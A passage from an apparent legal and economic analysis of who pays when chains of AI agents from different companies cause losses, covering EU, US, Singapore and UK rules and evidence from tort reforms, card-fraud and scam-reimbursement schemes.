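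These two considerations can point to different companies. B could have prevented the wrong payment most cheaply, but the developer of the language model inside B's agent might be the richest company involved. If the developer paid and could not recover the money from B, the customer would be fully compensated, but B would still have no reason to check. Kolt does not say which consideration should come first, but does identify a related problem with holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care than general ones. Well-resourced developers might stop making specialised agents and leave them to companies with less money to spend on safety.

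Burgess applies the Downstream Principle, which puts responsibility on the receiver, to each step of an agent's work. The agent is responsible for accepting the action the language model suggests, however inappropriate, and for accepting the result of the tool it then calls, even if that result is false.

Courts tried a similar approach, the last wrongdoer rule, and gave it up. The gas company had to pay even though the person who carried a candle into the gas-filled shop could have stayed outside. Under American law, as Yao explains, a business that carelessly supplies false information for someone else's guidance can also be liable for negligent misrepresentation to a person who justifiably relies on it and suffers a loss.

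B's report that the task was "completed", with a wrong account number attached, looks like information of this kind. The case against A for accepting it would be stronger if B's agent had reported that one digit was hard to read, because A would then have had a reason to check. Burgess concedes that negligent policies for offering or accepting outputs might change how blame is divided. A court that considers those policies is comparing the parties' fault, so the receiver's place in the chain no longer decides the case.

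## Statutes and contracts that assign liability by role

Comparing fault after an accident is flexible, but the results are hard to predict, so legislatures often settle part of the question in advance by assigning liability to a role. In Europe, liability depends mainly on who made a product and who made its parts. A recent California statute covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. Legislatures have not so far assigned liability to the last agent or the orchestrator as such. Companies then shift much of the loss among themselves by contract.

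### Makers of products and makers of parts

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), better known as the Product Liability Directive, is the most detailed of these laws. It makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defective product injures someone or damages certain kinds of property. It replaces a 1985 directive and settles a long dispute by counting software as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. An AI agent running on a company's remote servers is therefore also a product.

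Under the directive, a company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else develop it, sells it under its own name or builds it for its own use. An operator is not always a manufacturer. If B wrote the invoice reader it runs, B is both operator and manufacturer. If another company built and branded the reader, the directive applies to that company, and a victim seeking compensation from B must rely on another law.

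The victim has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. To decide this, a court considers whether the product keeps learning after its release and how other products used with it may affect it. An orchestrator could therefore be defective because it trusts other agents' output too readily. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the resulting harm, which avoids much of the difficulty that foreseeability causes in negligence.

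| Role | Liable to the victim when | Main way to avoid liability |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the whole product | The product, or a component within the maker's control, is defective | Show that the defect probably arose later and outside its control |
| Maker of a component | Its defective component made the whole product defective | Show that the defect came from the product's design or from the product maker's instructions |
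| Importer, authorised representative or, failing both, fulfilment company | The maker is based outside the EU | Mostly the same as for the maker |
| Distributor, and some online marketplaces | The victim cannot identify any of these companies in the EU | Name one, or its own supplier, within a month |

The roles of importer and distributor exist so that victims have someone they can sue in a European court. A marketplace for AI agents could count as a distributor if it led consumers to believe that it supplied the agents itself. It would then have a good reason to record who made each agent.

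### When a remote agent counts as a component

A component is anything integrated into a product or connected with it, including a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. The maker of the whole product is liable for a defective component only if the connection was within its control, meaning that the maker made the connection itself, authorised it or consented to it. Under the directive, a maker does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others.

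In a fixed pipeline, A chose B's agent and connected it, so A is responsible for B's defects as well as its own. Eon's case is closer to the opposite, because Eon lets customers paste in the web address of an agent their own team has built, and the customer decides to make the connection.

An orchestrator that finds B's agent during a task falls between these cases. A could argue that nobody at A approved B. The victim could answer that A's software made the connection, as A had designed it to. The victim seems to have the better argument, because the directive covers connections that the manufacturer makes itself and holds manufacturers responsible for their products' unexpected behaviour. But its drafters were thinking of televisions and smart fridges, and their examples don't include a product that chooses its own parts.

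If courts accepted A's argument, A could reduce its liability by vetting less. A list of approved agents would be evidence of consent, while an open search of the web might not be. Companies would then benefit from giving up control, which is the danger Kolt raised about liability that depends on control.

The developer of the language model inside B's agent could also count as the maker of a component. It might escape liability by showing that the defect came from how B designed the agent around the model. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

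### Who pays first and who pays in the end

The customer who loses $10,000 to a wrong payment gets nothing under the directive. It compensates only natural persons, so a business cannot claim for its own loss. Even a private customer cannot claim for pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury or damage to property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade-press article, points out how much this matters for agents that handle money.

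A different example shows how the directive divides a loss. Suppose a private customer asks A's orchestrator to tidy up family photographs. B's agent lists the duplicates, and C's agent deletes everything on the list. B's agent lists some originals by mistake, there is no backup, and restoring them costs €10,000. The directive covers the destruction of data if the owner doesn't use the data professionally and can't simply download it again.

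If A's product includes B's agent, the customer can sue A as the maker of the whole product, B as the maker of a defective component, or both. Their liability is joint and several. C may owe nothing even though its agent acted last, because an agent that deletes the files on a list is working as intended. To hold C liable, the customer would have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect a deletion agent to ask for confirmation or keep a copy.

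The customer will probably sue A, the only company he or she has dealt with. Neither contracts nor national law can limit what A owes the customer. A owes the same amount even if an outsider contributed to the harm, for instance by exploiting a security hole. Only the customer's own carelessness, such as ignoring an update that would have prevented the loss, can reduce it.

Once A has paid, it can seek recourse from B, but the directive leaves B's share to national law. If A's orchestrator had told B's agent to list "similar" photographs when the task required identical ones, B could avoid liability entirely, because the defect would come from A's instructions. This exemption covers a case that the economic model of disruptors misses, because the model counts an orchestrator that gives a vague instruction as having succeeded.

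A can also waive in advance its right to recover from B. The directive allows this when the maker of the software component is a small company, which in EU law means one with fewer than 50 staff and modest revenue or assets. Legislators wanted to protect small software firms and reasoned that the maker of the whole product is liable to the victim anyway. With such a waiver, A bears the whole loss whenever the customer sues A, so the two companies have in effect adopted an orchestrator rule. B then has little reason to check its work except the risk that the customer sues it directly. A would need to pay for a check or inspect B's work, as in the bargain between A and B over the invoice reader.

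### Making the case easier to prove

A rule about defective components is of little use if nobody can show which component was defective. The directive keeps the burden of proof on the victim but eases it in several ways. A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, and the court can require an understandable explanation instead of raw files.

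The court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaking such a rule. Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

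A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. A victim who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, even with the disclosed evidence, needs to show only that the defect or effect is likely. A victim suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works or why its workings make proof difficult. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

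In the photograph case, if A withheld its records, the court would presume that A's product was defective, and A would need evidence to rebut the presumption. Blaming B wouldn't defeat the customer's claim, because A is liable for components within its control. The presumptions help A less when it sues B afterwards, because they are meant for injured persons and national law governs recourse between companies. A could therefore lose to the customer on a presumption and then fail to prove the same facts against B.

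Some countries may relax the proof requirements further. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who follow the directive from the defendants' side, note that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts. They doubt that the directive permits this change, since it generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules. They also expect victims to sue where proof is easiest.

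The new rules apply to products that companies put on the EU market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than the directive said before it was corrected. With fewer than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed all the necessary laws, and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). These delays matter because a victim generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, only the national law that puts it into effect.

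Agents already on the market stay under the old rules until someone substantially modifies them. An update can count as a substantial modification if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee. An operator that replaces the language model inside an old agent may therefore bring the agent under the new law.

The customer with the lost payment is left with national law, mainly the contract with A. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including how hard it is to assign responsibility along the value chain. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash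 over AI liability rules* that Parliament's centrist parties disagree about bringing liability rules back.

### The AI Act's value chain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also assigns responsibilities by role, but it imposes safety duties and doesn't compensate victims. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses one in its work. The heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit assessment.

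Article 25 of the act, as adopted in 2024, determines when these duties pass to another company. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and share information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

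The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company whose tools, services or components it builds in. The agreement must set out the information and technical access that the provider will receive. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose AI models.

Paying invoices is not a high-risk use, so Article 25 would not apply to the invoice chain. If A used the same orchestrator to screen job applicants and relied on B's agent to read their documents, A would be the provider and would need an agreement with B. An orchestrator that picks B's agent seconds before using it can hardly negotiate one. Article 25 would therefore push A towards a fixed list of suppliers, in contrast to the incentive created by a narrow reading of control in the Product Liability Directive.

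These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Once the duties apply, they will affect compensation indirectly. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, so a system without logs would be presumed defective under the Product Liability Directive.

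Srinivasan doubts that the division into providers and deployers suits agent chains. When an agent calls another company's tool during a task, no single company can see all the decisions, and a deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

### California's missing defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The statute creates no new claim, so a victim still has to show why a particular defendant should pay.

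All three companies in the invoice chain developed or used an AI system, so on a plain reading, none of them could defend itself by arguing that an agent caused the wrong payment on its own. A could still argue that B was careless, B could argue that A should have compared the number with the invoice, and both could argue that C should have checked the name on the account.

The customer's simplest route is to sue A for breach of contract, so A will probably pay first. Claims against B and C are harder, because California courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship. If those claims succeeded, California would apply joint and several liability to the financial loss, and A could claim contribution according to fault. If a jury again found A 20%, B 70% and C 10% at fault, and B were insolvent, A and C would divide B's share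 in proportion to their fault, so A would bear about $6,667 and C about $3,333.

AB 316 itself settles none of this division. Srinivasan wants legislators to fill the gap for agents from different companies that combined without direct human authorisation, and offers three candidate rules:

- **Joint and several liability.** This protects the customer best, but a company with money may end up paying for one without.
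- **Proportional fault.** If B were insolvent, the customer would lose B's $7,000.
- **A rebuttable presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer.** This is the softer version of the orchestrator rule.

Srinivasan does not choose among the presumption, joint and several liability, and proportional fault. In an agent chain, only the presumption has the advantage of counting missing evidence against the company that designed the chain, which can refuse to work with agents that keep no records. Joint and several liability helps a customer who knows that someone was at fault but does not know who can pay, while proportional fault requires the most evidence. The presumption would work badly if A could overturn it just by showing that B's agent made the mistake, since A's failure to check might also have contributed.

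Two bills in the US Congress would also assign liability by role. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and make developers liable for defective ones. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would instead shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers disclose how those systems work. Either bill will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

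### Singapore's guidance

Singapore has so far relied on voluntary guidance. Srinivasan describes its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, as the first government framework aimed specifically at AI agents. Organisations that follow it limit what their agents can do, make named people accountable for them and agree responsibilities with outside suppliers. A court might use such guidance as evidence of reasonable care, but the framework does not specify whom a victim can sue.

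IMDA's May 2026 discussion paper goes further into liability but deliberately does not recommend a policy. It explains why dividing responsibility by role is attractive. Model developers can shape an agent's abilities but know little about how customers will use it. Companies further down the chain know how the agent is used but have less power to change its basic behaviour. The paper therefore suggests studying different responsibilities for each role, linked by disclosure between companies.

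It also proposes factors for assigning losses that nobody could have foreseen, when every company took the relevant precautions. These include how open the companies were with one another, whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent, and whether those who bear the risk also receive the benefit. On the last factor, B might argue that it earns perhaps $30 for reading an invoice and shouldn't insure a $10,000 payment. A and C could argue much the same, so this factor may favour a sharing rule.

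The invoice customer may have a stronger claim against B in Singapore than in California. The IMDA paper explains that whether B owed the customer a duty depends on foreseeability, the closeness of their relationship and policy. Singapore's courts apply this test to financial losses as well as physical ones. But they consider the contracts between the parties as part of policy, and if those contracts show that everyone expected claims to go through A, a court may decide that B owed the customer no direct duty.

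### Caps, indemnities and signed mandates

Contracts can shift much of the liability that a statute assigns, at least between companies. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. B might promise to cover every wrong payment, for example. But software suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at the fees a customer has paid over the past year. The indemnities that large AI developers have offered business customers mainly concern copyright and other intellectual property, so they would not cover a wrong payment.

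B's care depends as much on how a cap works as on its size. If B had to cover each wrong payment up to a limit, a $20 check would pay for itself at any limit above about $1,333, the same threshold as for an operator with few assets. An annual cap can give B much less reason to check. Suppose B reads 1,000 invoices a year for A, and its contract limits its total liability for the year to $30,000. B expects 20 wrong payments if it doesn't check the invoices and five if it does. Three are enough to reach the cap, so B will probably pay close to $30,000 either way. Checking every invoice would cost B $20,000 a year and reduce its expected payments by only about $1,700.

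A cap like this doesn't bind a victim who can sue under the Product Liability Directive, but it can limit what A recovers from B, subject to national law. A could then owe the victim full compensation and recover only part of it. Reed Smith advises companies to review their supplier contracts for this reason, and to make sure those contracts give them the information they'd need to defend a claim.

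Some contract terms leave the loss with the user. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, ActuIA reports. This also assigns liability by role, because the customer pays for giving an agent access, whichever agent made the mistake. It discourages customers from sharing passwords but gives the agents' operators no reason to improve. In some countries, payment fraud law limits banks' use of such terms.

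New payment protocols try to replace shared passwords with signed instructions. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. A user who is present can sign the exact purchase and price. If the user will be absent, they can instead sign limits in advance, such as the kind of goods and the most the agent may spend.

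A mandate is evidence about authority, but it doesn't by itself decide who pays. If the mandate in the invoice chain named the supplier and the amount but left the account number to the agents, it would show that the customer never approved a payment to a stranger, but not whether A, B or C introduced the error. If the customer had approved the wrong account number after B's agent supplied it, the mandate would protect C and weaken the customer's claim, even though the customer may have had no practical way to notice one wrong digit. A mandate that tied the payment to an account the supplier had verified would be more useful, because C's agent could refuse a number that didn't match.

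### What manufacturers do about recalls

Manufacturers have long had to divide losses caused by a supplier's part. Gudmundsson and colleagues recount that Sanyo and Lenovo shared the cost of recalling laptop batteries in 2007, although the fault lay in Sanyo's design. They cite a 2009 study by Chao, Iravani and Savaskan, who argue that sharing recall costs can improve quality and increase the profits of the whole supply chain.

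That result doesn't fit well with the simple view that the company at fault should pay for everything. It makes more sense if Lenovo could also reduce the risk, for instance by testing the batteries or designing the laptop to protect them. In an agent chain, A can test B's agent before using it and limit the damage a bad answer can do. Sharing the loss would preserve A's reason to take these precautions, but B's share would have to stay large enough to make B's own check worthwhile.

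Losses from a recall are also easier to share than losses from most agent failures. The manufacturer has a list of the parts it bought and a contract with the supplier, and the two usually expect to do business for years. Sanyo and Lenovo had a relationship before the batteries failed. An orchestrator that found B's agent a minute ago has no such relationship to protect, and B may not have agreed to share any losses.

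Sharing liability also fails when a supplier cannot pay its share, as with Takata's defective airbags. The recall was one of the largest in the car industry's history, and Takata went bankrupt, so carmakers could recover money only from what was left of the company.

A would be in the same position if one fault in B's agent cost thousands of customers money. An indemnity from B would be worth little unless B had insurance or had set money aside. The fault could affect every orchestrator that used B's agent on the same day, so B's reserves would have to cover many claims at once. A could require proof of insurance before letting its orchestrator call an agent, but that would exclude many small suppliers, which the Product Liability Directive's waiver is meant to help.

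### A record at every handoff

Every rule that divides a loss by fault or traces it to a defective part needs a record of what passed between the agents. Srinivasan would require a record at every handoff showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because even a complete log is no use if nobody can connect the agent with a company.

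Some of the technical parts exist. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has published conventions for tracing agents' actions and tool use. The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026 and has made identity a research priority. Srinivasan thinks the missing part is a law that makes companies use these tools.

The invoice chain has four handoffs, because A's orchestrator sends a request to each of the other two agents and receives an answer from each. A record of them would show that B's agent received an invoice with one account number and returned another. Srinivasan doesn't discuss what such records would cost, but their potential value can be estimated from the earlier figures. Under the orchestrator rule, with A running its own check, the total cost is $90 a task. If good records let a court hold B responsible whenever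 it skipped its check, B would check instead and the total would fall to $70. The records would be worth at most $20 a task, or $5 a handoff, compared with the orchestrator rule, and up to $40 a task compared with the last-actor rule, which costs $110. Storing a few lines of text costs far less, but a chain that handles $10 purchases has much less to gain from keeping records.

Security and legal compliance probably cost more than storage. Useful records contain bank details, private instructions and sometimes trade secrets, so companies have to protect them. A single store of every handoff is also an attractive target for thieves. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim can start a claim up to ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A company that wants to rebut a presumption may need its logs for that long, but European data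 protection law requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs.

Records can also hurt the company that keeps them. If B's log shows that its agent misread the number, that log is the best evidence against B. Without a legal duty to keep records, or a presumption against companies that have none, B may prefer not to keep them. A duty that applied only to large companies would leave gaps in the record wherever an orchestrator called a small company's agent, and a missing record of one handoff can stop A from proving its claim.

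## How people and companies behave when the liability rule changes

Every rule described so far depends on the prediction that a company will take more care if it expects to pay for failures. The closest real tests come from American accident law, where most states changed how careless parties share a loss, and from payment systems, where regulators and card networks decided who pays for fraud. Laboratory experiments add evidence about whom people blame when someone acts through another person or a machine.

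### When states limited joint and several liability

Joint and several liability can make one party pay for everyone, so victims have a reason to sue the richest party. Starting in the 1980s, most American states limited the rule. Under a typical reform, a defendant can owe all the damages only if it was responsible for at least half the harm.

In theory, making each defendant pay only for its own share of the blame could make accidents more or less common, because a rich defendant has less to fear and the others have more. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, studied the effect of such reforms on births. Under the old rule, if a doctor makes a mistake during a delivery and a nurse shares the blame, the patient can sue the nurse's employer, usually the hospital, for the full damages, so the hospital may pay for some of the doctor's mistakes. Currie and MacLeod expected the reforms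 to make doctors more careful by tying their liability more closely to their own conduct, and caps on damages to make them less careful.

The study used birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 for about 2.4 million births, a 10% sample from states that had changed at least one of four liability laws. It compared outcomes in the same counties before and after a change, using the other states to account for national trends. It also adjusted for each state's own long-term trend and for differences between mothers, such as age and education.

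After a state limited joint and several liability, complications that doctors can sometimes prevent, such as excessive bleeding, fell by 3.5 percentage points, or about 13%. Complications that doctors can't prevent during delivery, such as a breech position, didn't change significantly. Healthier mothers are therefore a less likely explanation, since both kinds of complication would then probably have fallen. The caesarean rate fell by 1.7 percentage points, from about 22%. Newborns' health scores stayed the same.

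Courts in Illinois and Ohio later struck down the reforms, which provided another test. When a court strikes down a law, the old rule applies to mistakes that doctors have already made, so a doctor who expects the decision has a reason to react early. A new reform applies only to mistakes made after it takes effect. Preventable complications rose by about 2.5 percentage points in the year before a reform ended, but didn't change significantly in the year before one began. This fits the theory well, but the evidence comes from only two states.

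The whole study has a similar weakness, because only seven states changed the rule during those years and some passed other reforms at the same time. The result for caesarean sections is especially fragile because it depends on allowing each state its own trend and on how the analysis handles births with no recorded delivery method. Among the 98.4% of births with a confirmed method, the reforms had no significant effect on caesarean rates.

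Caesarean rates are also an ambiguous measure of care. *The Differential Effects of Malpractice Reform* (Cano-Urbina and Montanera, 2023) found that one reform that reduced pressure on doctors lowered the rate among mothers who had started prenatal care on time, while another raised it among mothers who had not.

The result for preventable complications is stronger because it doesn't depend on the state trends and a separate set of records supports it. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a research review, describes Iizuka's study of hospital records from 1994 to 2007. The study also found fewer preventable complications after states limited joint and several liability.

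Doctors responded even though insurers pay nearly all of the damages and base premiums on doctors' specialty and area rather than their own record. Currie and MacLeod think doctors mainly fear the time and stress of a lawsuit and the harm to their reputation. Any payment to settle a claim goes into a federal database that hospitals can search. An insured operator of an AI agent might also have a reason to be careful if potential customers could look up its past failures.

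### Accidental deaths

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, studied many more reforms, using death certificates from 1981 to 2004, when more than 30 states limited the rule. They left out car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. The remaining accidents, such as falls, drownings and fires, killed about 17 people per 100,000 each year.

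These deaths fell by 2.8% after a reform, or by 3.4% once the study also accounted for other changes in liability law. These estimates imply that there would have been 1,400 to 1,700 fewer deaths a year if every state had adopted the reform. Deaths fell by about 6% among children aged five and under and by 4% to 5% among people over 65. They hardly changed among adults of working age, perhaps because workplaces have their own compensation system and safety rules.

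Several checks support the idea that people took more care. Deaths outside hospitals also fell, so better treatment of accident victims probably wasn't the reason. Death rates did not change significantly in the two years before a reform. The effect grew with time, from 2.9% for reforms up to five years old to 4.6% for older ones.

Carvell and colleagues suggest two reasons why weakening a victim's rights could reduce accidents. First, when a rich company expects to pay for everyone, the other parties have little reason to be careful, and the reforms made them pay more of their own share. Second, the reforms let a rich defendant pay less by showing that others were at fault, so even a party with no money might have to provide evidence and appear in court. In the invoice chain, A would have more reason to keep records of what B's agent returned.

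But an earlier study of accidental deaths, by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd in 2007, found no significant effect from the same kind of reform. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Rubin and Shepherd's decisions to count drug overdoses and not to allow each state its own trend. Carvell and colleagues had good reasons to change both, since overdoses were rising for reasons unrelated to liability. Still, a result that depends on such choices deserves less confidence than one that holds whichever choices are made.

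Reducing liability can also make people less safe. Some states let defendants subtract a victim's insurance payouts from the damages, which reduced what careless parties owed. Accidental deaths rose by about 4.5% after those reforms, although the effect seems to have faded after a few years. Together, the two results suggest that people take more care when they pay for their own mistakes than when someone else does.

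For an agent chain, this is evidence for dividing a loss by fault rather than letting one rich operator absorb it. However, the studies measured accidents, not compensation, and the reforms can reduce compensation when one party is bankrupt.

### Card fraud and missing chips

In October 2015, the main American card networks changed who pays when a thief uses a counterfeit card in a shop. Before then, the bank that issued the card usually covered the loss. Under the new rule, the side that had not adopted chip technology covered it. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could only read the magnetic stripe, the shop's side paid. If both sides had the technology, the bank still paid.

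The rule depends partly on each party's role, but also on whether that party took one particular precaution. The card and the payment terminal largely show whether it did, so nobody has to argue about what a reasonable shop would have done.

According to a 2018 Federal Reserve study, fraud on in-person card payments fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments, such as online purchases, rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Some thieves probably moved online, because a chip can't protect a purchase in which the buyer only types in a card number. It's hard to say how many did, because online shopping was growing anyway.

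A similar rule for the invoice chain might make C pay if it had not compared the supplier's name with the name on the account. C would then have a strong reason to add that check, but no additional reason to catch errors the check misses, such as a payment to the right supplier for the wrong amount.

### The UK's 50:50 split

The UK has adopted something closer to a pure sharing rule for authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money to an account the criminal controls. Consumers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023. Before the rule, many large banks refunded some customers under a voluntary code, but the firm that received the stolen money generally paid nothing.

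Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's firm usually pays within five business days, and the receiving firm bears half the cost, regardless of which firm could have stopped the payment more easily. Firms don't have to refund customers who were not cautious enough, and the rule doesn't cover international payments or payments to crypto exchanges.

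The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule, paid the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate it. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) uses data from 23 firms that handle about 95% of payments on the UK's main instant transfer system, along with a survey and 25 interviews. It compares scams from April to December 2023 with those in the first year under the rule.

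The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. People were also sending more money overall, so scams fell further as a share of payments, from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 to 35,000 a month. The number rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of scams involving small amounts.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected firms for comparison. It looked instead at whether firms changed their behavior more when the rule cost them more. The largest new cost was for incoming fraud, because almost no receiving firm had paid for it before. Firms responded by monitoring incoming payments and looking for accounts that criminals used to collect money. Some also delayed suspicious payments.

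Firms that had not followed the voluntary code described larger changes than firms that had. At one firm that had not followed it, the prospect of paying refunds led the chief executive to review fraud controls. The firm built new machine-learning models, held back risky payments and gave customers clearer warnings. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. A firm that had followed the code said the rule had sped up some improvements but had not "fundamentally led us down a different path".

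The fraud figures show a similar pattern. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud reduced them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates reduced them by at most 23%, and some not at all.

Part of this difference could be chance. A firm with an unusually bad year will tend to do better the next year even if it changes nothing, and a firm with an unusually good year will tend to do worse. For outgoing fraud, the rate at one of the five best firms rose by 64%. But chance is a less convincing explanation for large falls at all five of the worst receiving firms, especially when firms describe what they changed and why.

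Other changes may have helped. In October 2023 and October 2024, the UK extended a service that checks whether the name a customer enters matches the recipient's account. The service already covered about 90% of transactions, so the extensions probably explain only a small part of the fall. The evaluation also can't yet measure long-running investment scams, which victims may take 18 months to report.

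### Whether the UK rule was worth its cost

Some criminals seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses to international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through crypto exchanges also rose, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but that increase had begun before the rule. Whether the rule's benefits exceed its costs depends on how much of the international increase it caused.

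| Effect of the UK policies | Estimated value per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in the scams measured | +£73 million |
| Firms' extra spending on fraud prevention and administration | −£44 million to −£56 million |
| **Net benefit from these two effects** | **+£17 million to +£29 million** |
| Fall in scams not yet reported, if they follow the same pattern | +£18 million |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −£39 million |
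| **Net benefit with all four effects** | **−£4 million to +£8 million** |

Frontier Economics thinks the true balance is positive, because scams would probably have increased without the rule. This is plausible, since criminals were getting better AI tools and people were making more payments online. But the estimate in the last row is close to zero, and nobody knows how many scams there would have been without the rule. The evidence that firms changed their behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that the change was worth its cost.

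Firms refunded 65% of the value of scam losses, up from 54%, but their total spending on refunds stayed about the same because there was less fraud to refund. There was no evidence that customers became more careless, though only 24% of them knew about the policy, so most could not have been relying on it.

Sharing the cost also created some friction between firms. Some large firms were reluctant to investigate small claims that a smaller receiving firm wanted to examine before paying its half. At least one firm refunded small claims without asking the receiving firm for its half. The same could happen in an agent chain that handles small purchases. A might decide that recovering B's share wasn't worth the paperwork and bear the whole loss, even though the rule splits it.

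The PSR also began publishing firms' fraud records in 2023. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with competitors but rarely cited them as a reason for spending more on prevention, and there was no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. Doctors may care more about their records because hospitals check them when hiring. A public list of agent failures would therefore probably have more effect if orchestrators consulted it automatically before choosing an agent.

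Critics of the rule point out that many scams begin on social media or with a phone call, yet online platforms and telecoms companies don't have to pay. The PSR has called on both industries to help and plans to publish data on which platforms criminals use. A rule for agent chains would have the same gap if it split losses between A and C but left out B, whose agent made the mistake.

The UK results are most useful for judging what happens when a party that paid nothing starts to pay half. If B had to bear half of each loss in the invoice chain and nobody else was checking, its $20 check would reduce its expected payments by $75 a task, so it would have enough incentive to check. We can't tell from the UK results whether charging the receiving firm for the whole loss would have worked better, or whether charging it a tenth would have been enough, because no firm faced either rule.

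### Singapore's order of payment

Singapore took a different approach after about 800 customers of the bank OCBC lost S$13.7 million to scammers. Its Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams came into effect on 16 December 2024. Financial institutions and telecoms companies each have a list of duties and bear losses if they fail to perform them, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) describes as a "waterfall" approach.

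Under Singapore's proposed rules for phishing scams, a bank that breaches a duty should bear the full loss, even if a telecoms company has also failed in its duties, according to Fintech News Singapore's *FIs and Telcos May Have to Bear Full Loss for Phishing Scams* (2023). Telecoms companies are next in line because they play a secondary role in keeping payments secure. If both have performed their duties, the customer bears the loss, as Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023) explains. The duties include alerting customers to outgoing payments, for banks, and filtering out scam text messages, for telecoms companies. The final version added a duty to watch for fraud, Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2024) reports.

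This approach goes through the parties in a fixed order with a short checklist of duties, and the first one that breached a duty pays for everything. An investigator therefore doesn't need to divide the blame into percentages, and can check whether a bank sent an alert much more easily than whether it took reasonable care in general.

The framework has two likely weaknesses. First, a telecoms company that fails to filter messages pays nothing when the bank has also breached a duty, so it has less reason to be careful if it expects banks to fail often. Second, a company that has completed its checklist gains nothing under the framework from doing more. The UK rule avoids the second problem because firms there can owe a refund even if they have followed every procedure.

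In the invoice chain, a waterfall might start with A, which would pay if it had no record of the handoffs or had not set a payment limit. C would come next and pay if it had not checked the account name. B would also have to be on the list, because otherwise it would again have no reason to read the invoice twice. If none of them had breached a duty, the customer would lose the $10,000.

### Whom people blame in experiments

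Even a well-designed liability rule depends on judges and juries if it asks them to compare fault. Experiments suggest that people tend to blame others less when they act through someone else.

In a 2012 study by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, participants played in groups of four. The first player could choose a fair split, with five points for everyone, or an unfair one, with nine each for the first and second players and one each for the other two. The first player could also let the second player choose. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to get less could pay to punish the others. If the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, most of the punishment fell on the second. First players delegated more often when punishment was possible, so avoiding blame seems to have been one of their motives.

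Lucas Coffman also found in 2011 that people with no stake in the outcome punished someone less for an unkind act when that person had used an intermediary. If jurors think the same way, they may be too lenient towards a company whose orchestrator hands a risky task to another company's agent. A presumption against the orchestrator's operator would help correct this.

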